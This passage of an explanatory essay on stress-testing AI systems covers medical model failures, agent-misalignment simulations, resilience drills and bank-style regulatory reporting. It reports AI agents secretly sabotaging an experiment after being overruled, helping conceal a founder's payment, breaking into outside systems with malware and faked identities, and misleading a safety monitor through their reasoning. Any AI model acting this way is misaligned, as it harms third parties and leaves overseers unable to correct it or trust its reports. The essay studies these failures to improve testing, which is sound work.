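GPT-5 did much better than chance without the image, but only when the original wrong options were kept. This suggests it had picked up clues from the options or remembered the questions. The effect of reordering is less certain because it changed the score by at most ten questions. In another test of 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, although some of the new images may have been harder to read.

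An older model, GPT-4o, scored 3% on the 175 questions without images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing would be the safest response in a clinic, so a pass mark based on accuracy alone would penalise it.

Images can go missing when an upload fails. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the kind of instructions common in evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from non-existent scans and skin photographs, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. A hospital can run this test in minutes by removing an attachment and checking whether the system reports the image as missing.

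Stress tests can also reveal failures by adding information that should not change the response. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health a description of a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger, it displayed the helpline in none.

### Rare subgroups

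Tests of subgroups often include too few cases to rule out a large difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race on triage, but their data are compatible with a rate of missed cases among Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than among white patients. A developer should report such a result as "not yet known" rather than as a pass, and collect more cases.

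### Contradictions and conflicting instructions

Patients sometimes contradict the evidence, for example by denying that they drink when blood tests point to alcohol damage. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven models on such cases in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. GPT-5 reversed 27% of the judgments it had got right on clean versions of the cases, while DeepSeek reversed 6%.

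A compressed model, designed to run on cheaper hardware, reversed only 5% of its answers, but in a separate test with rambling patient histories, its score for picking out the relevant facts fell by 60%. Shen and colleagues conclude that it was stable because it took in too little of the input to change its answers. A stress test therefore needs to measure at least whether the answer changes and whether the system still does its job. With only 40 cases per test, the exact ranking of the models is uncertain.

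Stress tests for agents may put the agent in conflict with the people in charge. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulated an AI laboratory in which a project leader had overruled the agent's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. The other 11 models hid interference in one of their 220 combined runs, although several often interfered openly.

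### Hostile users

In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, a company founder tried to use an agent to conceal a payment of $35,000 to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite board minutes. In a second run, it refused to send the figure, and in a third, it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop acting.

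A single run could have supported almost any conclusion about GPT-5.5. An agent that behaves correctly in 90% of runs has only a 59% chance of behaving correctly in five runs in a row. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times per scenario and warn against using the results to rank models. They had searched for failures and adjusted some scenarios to particular models, so a low failure rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the scenarios in which it fails often.

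### How the format changes the result

Medical Economics reports that OpenAI objected to the ChatGPT Health study, saying that people use the tool in conversations with follow-up questions, not for a single answer. The study's prompt required the tool to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergency descriptions to six other models. With the original prompt, 17% of responses were not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages by choosing a letter, it was 21%.

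Every free-text answer that failed had recommended same-day care, which the graders, two language models, scored as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Most of the gap may come from how the graders converted prose into four categories. The results don't vindicate OpenAI, because free-text answers scored worse on these emergencies and neither study tested a conversation with follow-up questions. But the failure rate can triple when the format changes, so it is not a fixed property of a model. Testers should use the format that customers will use and report results for at least one other format.

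### Tests of resilience

Tests of resilience break something that the system depends on and record whether it keeps working, fails safely or makes matters worse.

| What goes wrong | How to test it | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model is unavailable | Block the connection | Raise an alarm and switch to a fallback |
| Overload | Send twice the traffic of the busiest hour | Handle urgent cases first and clearly refuse the rest |
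| Corrupted data | Return another patient's record, or report success for an update that failed | Check a second source, or stop |
| A safeguard fails | Switch off or mislead a monitor | A separate safeguard catches the problem |
| A person has to take over | Hand staff a case halfway through | Staff have the information and skill to finish it in time |

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They based their mix of faults on problems developers had reported in 1,774 public software projects. Across 1,350 runs on two open-weight models, faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one.

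Rabanser and colleagues reached a more reassuring result with 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed 20% of the time, and rewording the instructions caused more trouble. The most likely reason for the difference is how long the faults lasted. In the tests by Iannillo and colleagues, 91% of the faults were permanent, so retrying did not help. That share is probably higher than in ordinary use because developers tend to report faults that persist. An agent also can't finish some tasks with a broken tool, so part of the fall in its score is unavoidable, and safety depends on whether it tells the user about the failure.

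Corrupted data is harder to handle than an error message because nothing looks wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) inserted false information into simulated shop and airline tasks. In one kind of test, a tool reported that it had changed a flight booking when it had not. The agent could discover this by reading the booking again.

Across all the tests, agents relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it in 44 runs. In 27 of those runs, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the information, so the agent had not ignored it but had not yet looked. Requiring agents to check every update would help in those runs, but not in the other 17, where the evidence appeared before the agent used the information. Testers who recorded only that an agent was fooled could not tell which remedy it needed.

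Safeguards also need stress testing. In a test, Anthropic's after-the-event monitor missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, flagging only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when staff removed the model's written reasoning, in which the model insisted that everything was a simulation. The reasoning had misled the monitor as well, so the model and the monitor could fail together.

Backup suppliers can also fail together. If two AI services are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If every failure comes from a cloud host they share, both will be down at the same time for about 88 hours a year.

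### An outage drill in a hospital

A safe fallback is a simpler way of working that keeps people safe while the main system is unavailable. Recovery time runs from the start of a failure until the service is back to its normal standard and any backlog is cleared, so it can be much longer than the outage itself.

In this invented drill, a hospital takes 40 chest X-rays an hour. An outside AI service drafts a report on each and moves urgent images to the front of the queue. Radiologists can read 50 images an hour with the drafts and 30 without. When the service is unavailable, the fallback is for the technologists who take the images to mark any that look urgent, and for radiologists to read those first.

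The hospital runs the drill on stored images in a separate queue, so no patient has to wait. Six of the images need urgent attention. The radiologists know this is a drill, but they don't know what will fail.

- 10:00: the organisers block the connection to the AI service. New images wait for drafts that never come.
- 10:35: a radiologist asks why the queue is so quiet.
- 10:45: staff switch to the fallback, with 30 images waiting.
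- 13:45: the organisers restore the connection. The backlog has grown by 10 images an hour and is now 60.
- 19:45: radiologists clear the backlog, having gained 10 images an hour on it.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice the failure | 5 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Time to start the fallback | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Longest wait for an urgent image | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
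| Urgent images that staff marked after the switch | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Recovery time | 9 hours | 9 hours 45 minutes |

The fallback worked, though four images are too few to prove that staff will reliably spot urgent cases. The main weakness was that nobody noticed the outage. An alarm that goes off after five minutes without a draft would be easy to add. If staff then started the fallback by 10:15, the backlog would reach 45 images instead of 60, and recovery would take 8 hours 15 minutes.

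After adding the alarm, the hospital should repeat the drill under harder conditions, such as at night with half the staff, or with the alarm switched off. A later drill could have the service return drafts for the wrong patients, which would leave the queue looking normal.

### Turning an incident into a test

To turn an incident into a test, a developer has to identify which features made it dangerous and recreate them without real victims. Anthropic did this after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The features it identified were an impossible task, mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real, and an apparent way out. In the resulting test, a model has to find a hidden piece of information that it can reach only by going outside the permitted systems. An AI auditor simulates the internet around the model.

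The company counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as planting malicious software, faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The improvement over Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance, but the small difference between the two newer models could be.

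Anthropic also rebuilt part of the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, which could mean either that they were safe or that the test could not provoke the behaviour. But a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked in 38% of runs, so the test can detect a model that is prone to attack. More stress tests should include a system that is expected to fail.

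A test built from one incident may not predict how a model will behave in another. Anthropic placed its models at the decisive moments of the original runs and let them choose the next step. Opus 5 always held back in the Mythos 5 incident but almost never did in an incident involving a research model.

Anthropic warns against reading the 82%, 31% and 33% rates as forecasts. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The comparison between old and new models is more reliable than the rates, since all the models faced the same kind of auditor.

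### Can a system pass without being safe?

One objection to stress tests is that their scenarios follow past failures. Anthropic's history supports this objection, because before the incidents the company had never tested a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It helps to start from hazards instead of incidents. For example, testers can ask what an agent would do if its task were impossible, before any agent has reacted badly to an impossible task. Automated searches like that of Lynch and colleagues can find more scenarios. Neither method will find every scenario, so providers still have to monitor the system in use.

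A second objection is that developers can tune systems to known tests, even unintentionally. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On questions it had not been trained on, also without images, it outscored every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The same could happen with Anthropic's new scenarios, which are now a standard part of its testing before release. A developer can guard against this by withholding some scenarios from the people who train the model and writing new variants for each round. If a model behaves badly in 5% of runs on the familiar scenarios and 30% on new ones of similar difficulty, it has probably learned to behave well only in scenarios like the familiar ones.

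The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test. In Anthropic's simulation, recognition seems to have made behaviour worse, because models treated simulated harm as acceptable, although the usual worry is that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. In Lynch and colleagues' laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show an effect either way. Testers therefore can't simply adjust the results in one direction.

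More realistic tests, such as OpenAI's replays of real conversations with a new model, reduce the problem. Outage drills largely avoid it for the software, because the connection really is blocked. But the staff know they are in an exercise, and would probably react more slowly to a real outage on an ordinary night.

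## What regulators ask of stress tests and what they are told

Banking regulators have the longest experience of using stress tests to supervise companies. In 2009, during the financial crisis, American authorities tested 19 of the country's largest banks against the same hypothetical recession. They published each bank's estimated losses and told 10 of the banks to add about $75 billion of capital in total.

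British tests work in a similar way. In the Bank of England's 2025 scenario, the UK economy shrinks by 5%, house prices fall by 28% and unemployment reaches 8.5%. The banks estimate their losses and the Bank of England checks the figures. Suppose a bank starts with capital worth 14% of its risk-weighted assets, and the minimum is 7%. If it loses five percentage points, it passes with 9%, but if it loses eight, it falls to 6% and has to strengthen its capital, for example by paying smaller dividends. The annexes of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) give each bank's results. The Bank of England concluded that the banking system could support households and businesses even in a period of stress.

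This kind of test has a common scenario, an agreed way to calculate losses, published results that people can compare, and consequences for a bank that falls short. No AI test has all of these features yet. One obstacle is that an AI system has no equivalent of capital, the single number that every bad loan reduces. There is no common unit for measuring both a missed case of tuberculosis and an agent's break-in at another company.

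### The Bank of England's plans for AI

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be ready for market shocks driven by AI.

The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She rejected the Committee's view that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She agreed that stress tests are valuable and said the Bank would add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and work with other countries on simulations of AI trading agents, but she did not promise a separate stress test for AI. The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", according to Bruce (2026),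 in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*.

The operational work has advanced further. The Bank's 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a scenario about frontier AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the two regulators, 88% of responding firms expected the hacking abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

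The Bank's governor had told the Committee in July that tests should give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once, including through shared suppliers (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). He also warned that AI could cause outages without any attacker, because it finds so many software flaws that firms have to install fixes faster and with less checking. If one fix in 1,000 causes an outage, a firm that goes from 500 fixes a year to 5,000 should expect five outages a year instead of one every two years. The Bank is considering whether critical systems need stronger ways to recover, such as a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service.

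The 2027 test meets only part of the Committee's request, because it covers attacks and outages and the Committee asked about market shocks. The Bank's closest tool for market shocks is its system-wide exploratory scenario, in which firms describe how they would react to a shock, learn what the others did and respond again. AI was one option for the next such exercise, but nobody had decided by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which tests the effect on firms that have invested in AI but doesn't test the risks of using AI to trade.

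### Simulating traders that act alike

The simulation work is part of *Project Logos* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Agents built on large language models manage portfolios in an artificial market, and researchers compare the agents' decisions with those of simulated managers that follow fixed rules.

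A simulation of this kind usually repeats a short cycle:

1. Each agent receives its portfolio, its limits on risk, the current prices and some news.
2. It decides what to buy and sell.
3. The software calculates new prices from all the orders, and the next round begins.

Researchers run the market many times, then change one feature, such as the share of agents that use the same model or how vague the news is, and run it again.

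A simple calculation shows why that share matters. Suppose 10 funds each have a 10% chance of selling after a piece of bad news. Funds that use the same model always make the same decision, and the others decide independently.

| Funds using the same model | Average number that sell | Chance that at least five sell | Chance that all 10 sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.16% | 1 in 10 billion |
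| Five | 1 | 10% | 1 in a million |
| All 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

A regulator that examined each fund separately would see no difference between these markets, because every fund sells 10% of the time in all of them. But a sale by half the market is about 60 times more likely when five funds share a model. Real agents would not match perfectly, because their portfolios and instructions differ and their answers vary by chance. A simulation can measure how closely they do match.

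A supervisor would learn from the results which design choices make agents sell together, how far prices then fall and which safeguards help. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Breeden (2026) suggested testing market-wide limits similar to circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, and testing agents whose goals take account of public policy. If the supervisor also knew which models real funds use, it could judge whether their similarity was approaching a dangerous level. Agents might also collude. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, raised this risk in November, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

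A supervisor can't use a simulation of AI traders to work out how likely a crash is, because real markets also contain human traders. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues put language models into a classic trading experiment known for producing bubbles and crashes among people. Each market contained either copies of one model or several competing models. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) concludes that markets of language models are not similar to human ones and should not stand in for them. So a calm market of simulated agents is weak evidence that a market with both people and models would stay calm.

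Project Logos is still under way. BIS says the report will cover the simulation's design, observations of how the agents behave and ways to measure it. The project concerns how funds divide their money between investments, so its findings may not apply to agents that trade many times a second.

### Attacks on live banking systems

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that the authorities select to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least once every three years. In these tests, hired attackers test the firm's defences.

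Specialists first study who might attack the firm and how. A "red team" then tries those methods on the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, while only a few of the firm's staff know about the test. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together. The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the authority certifies that the test met the rules, whether or not the firm kept the attackers out.

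These tests avoid a weakness of outage drills, because most of the defenders don't know an exercise is going on. They also cover AI wherever it supports an important service. For example, a red team could hide instructions in an invoice that a bank's payment agent will read. But the rules don't require the attackers to target AI, and a bank may replace its models several times in three years. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England is updating CBEST, a similar British scheme, to reflect what attackers can now do.

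American bank regulators rely more on general guidance about model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. In 2011 they issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, telling banks to check how models behave with extreme inputs and to have competent people outside the development team challenge the models. In April 2026 they replaced it with guidance that ties the amount of testing to how much a bank depends on a model. The new guidance covers conventional credit-scoring models but not generative or agentic AI. A bank's AI payment agent could therefore fall outside it, even if the agent's mistakes would do more damage than a credit model's.

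### What frontier developers must report

The reporting rules for frontier developers concern tests that the companies mostly design themselves. Under the EU Code of Practice, a provider gives the AI Office a model report around the time it puts a model on the market. The report has to include:

- a description of the model and how it behaves
- the reasons for accepting its risks, with the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
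- full results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators

The random examples help a regulator check whether an evaluation tested what its title suggests. The conditions under which the case for safety fails are also close to what a stress test should find. But each provider chooses its own scenarios, so the AI Office can't easily compare two models. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

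California's SB 53 requires a public report with each new frontier model. In it, the largest developers must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they made under their own safety frameworks, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

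They must also report confidentially on risks from their own use of their models, such as an agent evading the staff who oversee it. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* quotes the clause, which requires a summary of "any assessment" of such risk every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. The clause doesn't require the state to agree to the schedule, and it sets no minimum contents, so a developer could describe a test without giving the number of trials or failures. Only the state sees these summaries, which could be very informative because most of the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 happened in testing or internal use.

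Illinois will add a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company did what its framework promises, whether its records support its published results and whether it left out unfavourable tests. These checks would be valuable, but a company can fully comply with a weak framework, so the audits would reveal more about safety if auditors could also repeat some of the tests.

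The table sets these arrangements beside a bank stress test.

| Test or report | Do all companies face the same scenario? | Who measures the result? | Can the public see each company's result? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank capital test | Yes | Banks, with checks by the Bank of England | Yes | The bank strengthens its capital |
| EU penetration test | No | Hired attackers | No | The firm plans and makes fixes |
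| EU model report | No | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Sometimes, in summary | The developer must reduce the risk before going ahead |
| SB 53 public report | No | The developer | Yes, in summary | Whatever the developer's framework promises |

### The complaint against OpenAI

A company that writes the rules for its own reports can still be accused of breaking them, as OpenAI was in September 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project says OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6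 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, and so broke SB 53 at least three times. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It said it publishes its findings in system cards, the reports it issues with its models, and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing serious risks. The company said the newer framework explains how those practices fit particular legal requirements.

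This reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. OpenAI published a cyber rating for Astra under the older framework, giving it the highest level, "Critical". That gives readers much the same information as a tier would. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned a tier without publishing it. If so, the question is whether its public reports adequately summarised the assessment, as SB 53 requires. If it never made the assessment, it seems to have broken its own framework. Nobody outside the company can tell which happened. California's November lawsuit may not settle this, because it relies on other laws.

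The complaint also suggests that SB 53 gives companies an incentive to be vague. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their rules but then have to follow them. A company that promises three tiers in four categories can be caught breaking its promise, while one that promises only to "consider relevant risks" probably can't. A minimum form for the reports would reduce that incentive.

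### A report that a regulator could use

The form could be short. In the invented example below, a bank's AI agent looks up the recipient of each large payment in a register of accounts linked to fraud, then releases or holds the payment. The bank set the pass mark in advance. At every level of severity, the upper end of the 95% interval for fraudulent payments released must be below 5%.

| Field | Entry |
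|---|---|
| System version | Payment agent 4.2, including its language model, instructions and tool settings as of 3 March |
| Scenario | The register still answers queries, but its supplier has stopped updating it |
| Severity | Data one hour, one day and one week old |
| Trials | 300 fraudulent payments at each level, all to different accounts |
| Failures | The agent released 0, 6 and 48 fraudulent payments. In 41 of the 48 cases it never checked the date of the data |
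| Uncertainty | 95% intervals of 0–1.2%, 0.7–4.3% and 12–21%. All cases come from one year of fraud records, so the true uncertainty is larger |
| Result | Pass at one hour and one day, fail at one week |
| Fix | Separate software now holds every payment when the data are more than 12 hours old. In a repeat test with week-old data, it held all 300 new fraudulent payments, and also all 300 ordinary payments |
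| Untested conditions | Customers who try to trick the agent; a register that gives a false date; several banks with the same agent and the same register |

An average would have shown only that the agent stopped 94% of fraudulent payments. The detail about dates explains most of the failures on week-old data and supports using a fixed rule instead of training the model further.

The entry on the fix matters just as much, because the new rule stops the fraud by holding every large payment for an employee to check. If the bank makes 10,000 large payments a day and each check takes five minutes, it would need more than 100 people to clear a day's payments. The regulator should therefore ask for a drill with the staff before it accepts that the problem is solved. The last row gives the regulator a reason to ask other banks whether they use the same agent, which no bank could find out alone.

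### What to publish, and whether to share scenarios

Some of this report would help criminals. Anyone who knew that the agent ignored the age of its data could wait for the register to fail, or try to make it fail. The EU keeps the findings of penetration tests confidential for this reason, and Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the Bank of England can't disclose information about individual firms' preparedness.

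Secrecy also causes problems, because customers and investors can't favour safer companies, outside researchers can't spot a badly designed test, and no one can question a regulator that overlooks a poor result. A sensible approach would be to give the regulator the full report at once and publish the system version, the general type of hazard, the number of trials, the failure rates and the uncertainty. The exact scenario could be published once the company has fixed the weakness. If a weakness can't be fixed, as with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, disclosure may still help users more than it helps attackers.

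The trade secrets argument is weaker for results than for methods. A company may have good reason to hide how it trains a model or builds a test, but publishing a result such as "48 failures in 300 trials" reveals neither. Publishing it may embarrass the company, just as a poor capital test result may embarrass a bank.

The choice between giving every company the same scenario and designing one for each system depends on what the regulator wants to learn. A common scenario allows comparison and can expose a weakness that many companies share, such as dependence on one cloud supplier. But it may miss the main danger of a particular system, and companies can prepare for it. If all banks prepare for the same hypothetical crisis, they may all be unprepared for a different one. A scenario designed for one system, like the attack plan in a penetration test, reveals more of that system's weaknesses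 but is of little use for comparing it with others.

Regulators could combine common scenarios with company-specific ones. For AI agents, the common scenarios might cover a few hazards that almost any agent could face, such as an impossible task, a tool that returns false data and a monitor that stops working. Outside evaluators would write new versions each year and keep them from developers until the test. Each company would add scenarios based on how its own system is used and explain its choices to the regulator. The common scenarios would need the same definition of failure, access to tools and number of trials at every company, because a difference in format alone can triple a measured failure rate.
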